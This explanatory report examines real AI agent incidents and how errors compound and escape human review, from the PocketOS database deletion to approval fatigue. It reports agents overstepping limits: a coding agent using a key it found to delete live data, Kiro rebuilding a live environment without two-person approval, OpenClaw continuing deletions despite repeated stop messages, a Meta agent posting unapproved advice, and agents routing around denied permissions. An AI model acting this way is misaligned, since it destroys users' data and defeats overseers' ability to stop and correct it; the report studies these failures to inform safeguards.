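On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which makes booking and customer-record software for car rental firms, lost its main database and the backups stored with it. According to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a login problem. It searched for another key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed data to be deleted at Railway, which hosted the database. The agent used the key to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data. The deletion required one command and took nine seconds.

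Crane publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

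Railway told Crane on 27 April that it had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. It adds that anyone who deleted a volume by hand on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but a deletion ordered by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions ordered by programs.

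The two companies disagree about whether the key's powers could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway key of this kind came with full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower keys existed, but conceded that the process for creating a key did not make that option obvious. Either way, the key had full powers before the agent found it, and a carelessly written script could have caused the same loss.

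The agent's instructions included a rule against destructive actions that the user had not requested, but the rule failed to prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had violated. This list is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model can write a plausible explanation whatever the cause. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case from July 2025, in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. They argue that a ban in a prompt is one more instruction for the model to weigh against the others, whereas a key without permission to delete would have made the deletion impossible.

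An emergency stop would not have saved the PocketOS database, because a single action did the damage. A stop can still help when an agent acts quickly but the damage builds up file by file. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* covers a claim that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. At that rate, stopping it after ten seconds would have saved roughly nine-tenths of the files.

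### Amazon's Kiro

According to Wang and colleagues, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave the company's coding agent, Kiro, a bug to fix in December 2025. Kiro worked with the engineer's elevated permissions, which let it change a live system without the required approval from two people. It deleted and rebuilt the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

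Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It calls the interruption brief but gives no duration. The 13-hour figure comes from the Financial Times, as PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* notes. The same article quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro requests authorisation before any action unless users configure it differently. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

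A person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, as Amazon says, but that doesn't rule out a role for AI. A company gives an experienced engineer wide permissions because it trusts that person's judgement, and an agent using those permissions acts without that judgement. The approval rule was meant to have a second person check a decision before it affected a live system, but in this case even the first person had apparently not made the decision. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it also thought a check was missing. Even if an agent makes no more such mistakes than engineers do, it could cause more damage if it gets further before anyone looks.

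The harm seems to have been small, and probably less than that caused by one Saturday morning without rental bookings. For thirteen hours, customers couldn't use Cost Explorer, which shows what they are spending on AWS. Amazon says the interruption affected one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it.

### Stop messages that did not stop anything

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. In her explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she said this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session because the model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. The condensed version left out her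 instruction to wait.

Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again in capital letters, but it kept issuing commands. She then ran to the computer hosting the agent. It stopped only when she shut down its processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

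In the formula, T was almost zero and S was several minutes. A person was watching, understood the problem and objected immediately, yet Wang and colleagues report that she lost more than 200 emails. They call the loss irreversible, but a screenshot that Willison describes shows the agent moving mail to the trash, so some of it may have been recoverable.

The stop messages went through the same chat as all her other instructions, and nothing outside the model enforced them. Wang and colleagues found this problem repeatedly, and people generally regained control from outside the conversation, by using another device or asking an administrator. In 2017 a German man could not silence his Alexa speaker by phone when it began blasting music at two in the morning, and police had to enter his flat and unplug it. Chat is a convenient way to direct an agent, but a user who relies on it to stop the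 agent may be unable to do so.

### A person in between at Meta

Having a person carry out an AI agent's advice doesn't always prevent harm. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the agent publicly posted a reply meant only for the engineer, without approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to access.

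Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone exploited the access. Meta defended the agent, according to Futurism, by saying that it "took no action aside from providing a response", that a footer labelled it as a bot, and that the engineer could have made other checks.

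This defence is partly right, because the agent's advice went to a colleague who made the change to the system and could have rejected the advice. But posting to the forum was also an action, and it removed the one check Meta had intended, which was for the engineer running the agent to read the reply first. The colleague may have assumed that someone had already read it. Unlike the tired parent in the dosing case, who had no way to recognise the missing limit, this professional apparently could have checked the advice but did not.

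### Noticing a harm and undoing it

A fast action isn't necessarily hard to undo, and a harm that people notice immediately may still be permanent.

| Incident | What the agent did | When someone noticed | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleted a database in nine seconds | Within ten minutes | Yes, after about three days |
| Yue's inbox | Deleted over 200 emails in a few minutes | At once | Perhaps, for mail still in the trash |
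| Kiro | Deleted and rebuilt one environment | Within the 13 hours it reportedly lasted | Yes, the service came back |
| Meta | Posted one wrong reply | Within two hours | Meta could close the access, but not erase what anyone had seen |

PocketOS was lucky that Railway kept disaster backups. When a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear one project's temporary files, it wiped an entire section of the hard drive. Wang and colleagues report that the command bypasses the recycle bin and that attempts at recovery largely failed, so catching the mistake within a second would have made little difference.

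Restoring data also doesn't make up for the time people spent without them. PocketOS got its records back long after the Saturday customers had come and gone. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list. When the user asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's original place. The stranger had never used the agent and might not have known why the place was gone.

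Harm from what an AI system says can also be impossible to repair. Of the 42 incidents without an effective remedy, 22 involved systems with low autonomy, and most of those involved something the system had said. Microsoft's Copilot falsely presented a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the answer, but similar ones reappeared within three days. Errors can therefore persist after discovery even when the system isn't an autonomous agent. But after an agent acts, the original state of the world may no longer exist, whereas a false statement leaves the facts intact for someone to state correctly.

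These cases reverse the usual pattern of delay. For drugs and sleeping advice, most of the delay came before the responsible people accepted there was a problem. At PocketOS, detection took minutes, and nearly all the delay was in the repair. Railway also changed its system within days, perhaps because nobody could dispute that the database was gone. Companies may still argue over whose mistake it was, as Crane and Amazon both did, but that need not delay a fix.

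### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated systems sometimes acted too fast for their supervisors to step in long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how it happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

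Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function was supposed to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and never retested the function. In July 2012 Knight introduced new code that reused the old function's on-switch for something else, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that switch set activated the old function on that server, and it kept buying and selling without a limit. It produced over four million trades from 212 customer orders, at roughly 1,500 trades a second.

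Knight had time to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01 am, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up, but the account also held trades from other sources, so they couldn't tell where it came from. The monitoring screen lagged behind and could not block orders.

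Staff then tried to correct the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse. Orders still arrived with the switch set, and the old function now responded to it on those servers as well. A rollback is usually the safest quick fix, but Knight rolled back to a version that it had not tested in its current form for seven years.

Unlike the damage from the PocketOS deletion, Knight's losses grew every minute, by about $10 million on average. If the losses had built up evenly and Knight had disconnected the router after five minutes, it would have lost around $50 million. The SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff could have stopped the losses but kept looking for the cause while the system went on trading.

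### What a circuit breaker would have caught

Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading in a single stock or the whole market when prices move too far too quickly. They trigger regardless of what caused the movement, and no human has to react in time. They work well against panics, where falling prices lead more people to sell, because a pause gives everyone time to check whether there is a reason for the fall.

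Circuit breakers respond to prices, however, and a faulty system can lose a lot of money without moving prices far enough to trigger one. Knight traded 154 stocks that morning, and the SEC lists 37 in which the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A breaker set at 10% could have halted those, if the price moved fast enough, but probably not most of the other 117. A market-wide breaker would have helped even less. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others, so its effects on overall prices largely cancelled out. A halt also doesn't reverse trades that have already been completed.

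A limit on Knight's own orders would have worked much sooner. The account where the trades piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about one second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Similar limits could help with agents whose errors build up. If Yue's email program had blocked the agent after ten deletions, she would have had time to reach her computer. A cap on the number of deletions would not have protected PocketOS, because a single deletion caused the damage there.

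## How does one mistake multiply across steps, agents and copies?

Each of Knight's trades lost money independently of the others. But in much of the work people give AI agents, later steps depend on earlier ones, so one wrong figure near the start can spoil everything that follows. Other agents may then build on the result, and if many companies use the same model, the same mistake may occur at all of them.

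### Many steps in a row

Suppose an agent performs each step of a task correctly 99% of the time, and the task fails if any step is wrong. If errors are independent, the agent has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 steps correctly. If a check after each step catches and fixes nine errors in ten, one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the chance of success rises to about 90%.

By the same arithmetic, an agent can complete roughly ln s / ln p steps with probability s, where p is its accuracy per step (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*). For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, though agents with those two accuracies would score almost the same on a short test.

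Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's results fit fairly well with a simple rule in which the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Under this rule, the horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

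Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton gives the chance of completing a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the two rules give very different answers about reliable work:

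| Chance of success required | Longest task at a constant failure rate | Longest task if k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, a ratio between those in the two columns. METR had too few tasks to measure success rates as high as 95% with confidence. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as his, so Ord calls horizons at that level deeply uncertain. Anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with a customer database needs to know the 99% horizon but has a good estimate only of the 50% one.

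Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve can't establish that agents become more reliable as they get into a task, even if the failure rate falls, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure in each hour and the other half a 50% chance, and neither rate changes. Agents would then complete 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. These totals imply a failure rate that falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, but only because the later successes come mostly from the easier tasks.

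Running each task twice helps distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should succeed twice at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once at a two-hour task, or 53% of the time in the example. If the rate rises within a task, double successes should be more common than that. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear sign of a falling rate in any model. In METR's first dataset, the results for the five strongest models suggested a rising rate. The evidence for a rise was weaker in the newer dataset. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, excluding those with estimated times, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

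The test assumes that repeated runs are independent. It also can't show whether errors build up or whether longer tasks are just harder for an AI than their human working time suggests. To find out, researchers have to examine what happens during the task.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a task so simple that they could hardly fail for lack of knowledge or a plan. Each model had a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

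The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so an old error did not automatically make the new step wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the record was clean, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on text, where the most likely continuation resembles what came before, so a long list of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

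Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not have this weakness. With this "thinking" switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, which may explain the difference. Thinking also let models get much further in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that is about one error in 10,000 steps.

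These results are from 2025, and the effect probably matters less now that strong agents normally reason before they act. Adding numbers is also far from real work, although Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in agents on more realistic tests, including one of online shopping. An agent that ignores its earlier answers can't be misled by them, but most jobs require it to use them.

Agents can now finish much longer tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Under Ord's original rule,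 an agent whose horizon rises from one hour to 16 fails a sixteenth as often per hour of work.

Some of this progress probably comes from better recovery after mistakes. For its 2025 paper, METR read failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model and found the newer one much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the same unsuccessful action. The formula that gives 37% after 100 steps leaves out such recovery, so its figure is too low for agents that can notice a mistake.

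A mistake isn't always easy to see. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a computer can score all of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that software errors surface quickly, whereas long-range planning often has no correct answer to compare with, and early errors affect every later step. For example, a program with a missing bracket won't run, but an answer about children's medicine can leave out the maximum daily dose and still read well.

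### Teams of agents

A company can divide a task among several agents, which shortens the chain of steps each must complete but adds handovers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The study used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all, and gave teams and single agents the same overall computation budget. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their results without comparing them. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. Agents in decentralised teams debated with one another, and hybrid teams had a lead agent and some direct contact between the other agents.

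| Structure | Average success | Failure rate compared with one agent | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

(The third column follows from the second. Kim and colleagues themselves give about 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio.)

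The last column, the amplification factor, measures how much extra work came from failures to coordinate, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' working records. It does not mean that independent agents got 17 times as many results wrong. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if n agents each do one part of a job and any error spoils the whole, the job fails at most n times as often as a single part. The teams behind these averages had no more than four agents, so a ratio of failure rates could not exceed four. Kim and colleagues also found that the amplification factor had no significant effect of its own on success once they took other measures, such as coordination overhead, into account.

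The *Biological Motifs* model better shows what a lead agent can do. If five agents each have a 2% chance of error, the job fails 9.6% of the time. If a lead agent catches three-quarters of the errors, the chance of an uncaught error falls to 0.5% per agent and the job fails about 2.5% of the time. Kim also found that a lead agent helps with at least one kind of error. Centralised teams left out previously established information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams. The missing dose limit is an omission of this kind.

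Whether a team of agents is better than a single agent depends mostly on the task. In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one agent could read company filings while another searched the news. In a planning game where each move depends on the one before, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while a team of agents working independently succeeded only 17.0% of the time. Splitting up such a task means the agents have to communicate more, which leaves less of their budget for the task itself.

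A lead agent can also spread an error faster than anyone else. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim in a team somewhat like an infection. In each round, an agent that reads the claim in another agent's message adopts it with probability β, and an agent that has adopted it drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the claim, their number is multiplied each round by about:

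1 − δ + βρ

Here ρ measures how closely the agents are connected. If six agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 5. The claim spreads if βρ is greater than δ, and otherwise it dies out.

Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in teams where every agent read every other agent, and by the end about 98% of the agents had adopted it. The best-fitting values were 0.37 for β and 0.025 for δ. At those values, the claim would spread even between two agents, where ρ is only 1. In teams with a central agent, every agent adopted the claim, and the best-fitting values were 0.67 for β and zero for δ.

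This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose centralised teams amplified errors least. The most likely explanation is that their lead agent had to compare and check results, whereas a central agent that only passes messages on gives every other agent the same false claim. Xie and colleagues planted their errors, so their results don't show how often a team would produce one by itself. Automated scoring can also make errors seem to spread when agents are in fact catching them. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), when one agent in a holiday-planning team warned that another had the wrong details, the automated judge counted the warning as a new error.

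### What the checking agent compares

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found that putting a checking agent at the end of a chain of agents removed few errors. In chains that produced financial analysis, 60.7% of errors survived to the end without a check and 58.4% survived with one, because earlier agents had already removed the details the checker needed. For example, the first agent might write that sales grew by 8% when the accounts give 2%. If the second turns this into "strong growth" and the third recommends expanding the business, a checker that receives only the recommendation has no figure to compare with the accounts.

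However, the evidence is often still available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. No agent acted on it in 88% of those runs, so useful evidence went unused in 63% of all failed runs. Hindsight inflates this figure somewhat, because a researcher who knows the error can find the relevant line far more easily than an agent in the middle of the task. Still, it suggests that many checkers need to read more of the record rather than become smarter.

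Checkers also need a record that the first agent did not write. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the fifth-most-similar document in a collection and got the ranking wrong. The checker compared the answer with the agent's record of the ranking, found that they matched, and gave the answer a score of 0.9998 out of 1. A stronger model in the same role noticed that something was missing. But both models approved a database repair after comparing it with the database that the agent had just repaired.

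The dosing assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose one agent summarises the medicine label and drops the daily limit, a second writes the answer from the summary, and a third checks the answer. The third agent will find no error if it compares the answer with the summary, but the same model would have a good chance of noticing the missing limit if it compared the answer with the printed label.

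Ten checkers who approve an answer based on the same summary provide about as much reassurance as one. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) points out that a large majority in a vote among agents may reflect a single mistake in a source they share.

### A thousand copies

Agents that run the same model can make the same mistake without exchanging a message. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing in a given month.

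| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a month | 10 | 10 |
| Usual month | Between 3 and 19 failures | No failures |
| Chance that none fails | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

Independent and identical errors cause the same average harm but call for different preparations. With independent errors, about ten companies have trouble every month, the other 990 can take over some of their work, and everyone soon learns what the failures look like. If the errors are identical, all the systems fail together in one month in 100, so companies usually have no failures to learn from, and when the systems do fail, no working copy is left to take over.

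Identical errors also make backups useless. Suppose a company runs three systems that are each wrong 1% of the time, and follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If they share all their errors, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single system.

Real systems lie between these extremes, but even a weak correlation between errors matters when there are many copies. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 copies provide about as much information about the failure rate as ten independent ones (1,000 divided by 1 + 999 × 0.1). A company that counts every copy as separate evidence may be far too confident in its estimate.

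In METR's data, a model that tried the same task several times either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites. Independent runs would have done so in about 60%. This doesn't prove that the runs failed for the same reason, since some tasks may be too hard in several ways. But trying again with the same model is less of a safeguard than the success rate alone suggests.

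Switching to a different model gives limited protection, because different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Part of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. If that continues, the models that companies most want to use will also be the worst at catching one another's mistakes.

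Deliberately mixing models can also lower performance. The study of agent teams included 13 mixed teams on a web research task. Centralised teams with mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model, and decentralised ones gained only two points. A company might accept that loss to get more varied errors, but it would first have to show that the errors do vary.

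Kleinberg and Raghavan studied the underlying problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Suppose two firms hire from the same applicants, one after the other. If both use the same algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same ranking, which has the same mistakes. If each firm uses its own judgement, the second may recognise a good applicant whom the first underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the two firms' hires can be worse overall with the shared algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. Each firm may still have good reason to adopt it. A shared algorithm that is much better than human judgement would still improve the overall results.

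Shared errors can also be easier to fix. Engineers who face the same fault can share what they learn, instead of each having to diagnose a different one from scratch. Once someone finds the cause, one correction may reach every copy, as OpenAI's rollback of the flattering version of GPT-4o did.

### The fault in Lovable's apps

That advantage shrinks when the faulty system makes things that go on existing without it. Lovable builds web apps from descriptions in ordinary language. Semafor reported in May 2025 that a scan of 1,645 of these apps had found more than 170, about one in ten, with missing or weak rules on who could read which database records. Strangers could look up users' private data in those apps.

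The apps were therefore neither independent nor identical. They came from the same tool, which tended to make the same mistake, but people had asked for different things, and some apps stored no private data or had adequate rules. If 170 programmers had each made a security mistake of their own, someone would have had to inspect every app separately. Here one scan could look for the same weakness in all of them. (An attacker could run the same scan, which makes a shared fault more urgent to fix.)

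Correcting Lovable would protect only apps built afterwards. Each existing app had its own database, and its owner had to change the access rules. Many owners had probably chosen Lovable because they couldn't write software, so they would have struggled to judge whether a rule was right. Lovable added a security scan to help them. Matt Palmer, who had reported the flaw and worked for a competitor, Replit, objected that the scan checked whether an app had access rules, not whether they worked. An app could therefore pass the scan with a rule that let everyone in.

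Suppose Lovable had warned all 170 owners properly, and each had a 90% chance of repairing the app within a month. About 17 apps would still have been unrepaired after that month, and the chance that all 170 owners acted in time would have been less than one in ten million.

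## Can people check agents' work as fast as it is produced?

Unlike many of Lovable's customers, professional programmers can check the code an agent writes, but agents write it faster than people can read it. At one company that used AI to double its programmers' output, the share of changes that went through without human review roughly tripled. The company's usual measures of trouble barely changed, but they include only faults that somebody has found.

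### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose a reviewer has two hours a day for checking code and spends 15 minutes on each change, so she can check eight a day. Her team starts using agents and now produces 16 a day. If she still takes 15 minutes, the backlog grows by eight changes a day. After 20 working days, 160 changes are waiting, which would take her another 20 days to check. To keep up, she would have to cut her time to seven and a half minutes per change, or read half of them and let the rest through without checking them.

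How a backlog affects users depends on whether changes go live before or after review. If changes wait for her approval, users get improvements and repairs late. If they go live first, a 20-day backlog means that any fault only a reviewer would notice goes undetected for 20 more days.

Shorter checks avoid the backlog but miss more faults. Suppose a 15-minute check finds 80% of faults. If each minute of reading has the same chance of revealing a fault not yet found, a check half as long finds only about 55%.

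| Changes a day | What she reads | Minutes for each | Faults missed in 100 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | All | 15 | 8 |
| 16 | All | 7.5 | 36 |
| 16 | A random half | 15 | 48 |
| 16 | The riskier half, with 90% of the faults | 15 | 22 |

If output doubles and she reads each change in half the time, she therefore misses four and a half times as many faults. She misses even more if she skips changes at random. She misses the fewest if she concentrates on the riskier half, but only if she can tell which half that is.

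Waiting times also rise before the work exceeds her capacity, because changes arrive in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is the average review length divided by 1 − u, where u is the share of her reviewing time that the work fills. If reviews average 15 minutes, a change takes an average of half an hour, including the wait, when u is 50%, and two and a half hours when u is 90%.

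### One company's doubled output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose technology chief set engineers a target in June 2025 of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

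By the study's last month, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase, and the study's main estimate is that it raised the number by a factor of 1.46. Reviewers still had to handle all the additional pull requests, and the number of developers had also grown.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
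|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The company saw some of each outcome in the example. Waits grew during 2025, until one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from the first saved work to the end. Waits then fell, but mainly because more changes bypassed careful human review. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took more than 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the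 number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. Before the target, too, about half of all pull requests received only an approval without a comment.

### Do flat revert rates mean sound code?

Developers can undo a faulty change with another pull request, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed about the same, and the share that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same code repository.

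The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because it also rises when reviewers are more lenient. Reverts are better evidence, but a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and developers find and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4%, and developers find and revert only a quarter because they have read less of the code, the revert rate is still 1%. But the share of changes with an undiscovered fault has tripled, from 1% to 3%.

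Rapid growth also dilutes the revert rate. If volume grows by 10% a month and reverts come three months after the faulty change, the rate will be a quarter lower than at a steady volume.

He and colleagues also estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have repaired new faults, or old ones that nobody previously had time for. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not have the company's records of reported bugs.

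They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. This seems right, because a surge of changes that broke things immediately would probably have led to more reverts. But the result doesn't rule out faults that take longer to notice. The Codex fault that made some programs 11 times slower took 100 days to correct, so a two-week window would have missed it. To find out how many such faults there are, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of merged changes.

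Programmers can at least test much of their code automatically. Reid and colleagues note that checking an agent's legal work requires a qualified practitioner. A law firm that doubled its output of contracts would have fewer ways to reduce its reviewers' workload than a software company would.

### Approving by habit

A person supervising a coding agent has to judge its actions as well as its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these tasks separately, so little is known about whether developers who read code carefully also look closely at the actions they approve.

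Many agents ask permission before they run a command, which can mean hundreds of requests in one session. People who get that many tend to stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, which even an alert user can't judge without opening the script.

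According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission requests, and many probably do so by reflex. Anthropic published the figure to explain why it was making fewer requests the default, so it had a reason to present manual approval as weak. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Judging how well users review requests requires knowing whether the 3% they reject include the harmful ones.

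Refusing permission may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another way to do the task when a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected only to one command, but not if they objected to the agent's goal.

### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

Even without fatigue, automation bias can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem as an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practices and knows about what is going on, yet the operator still has to take over when the system fails, often in rare and difficult cases.

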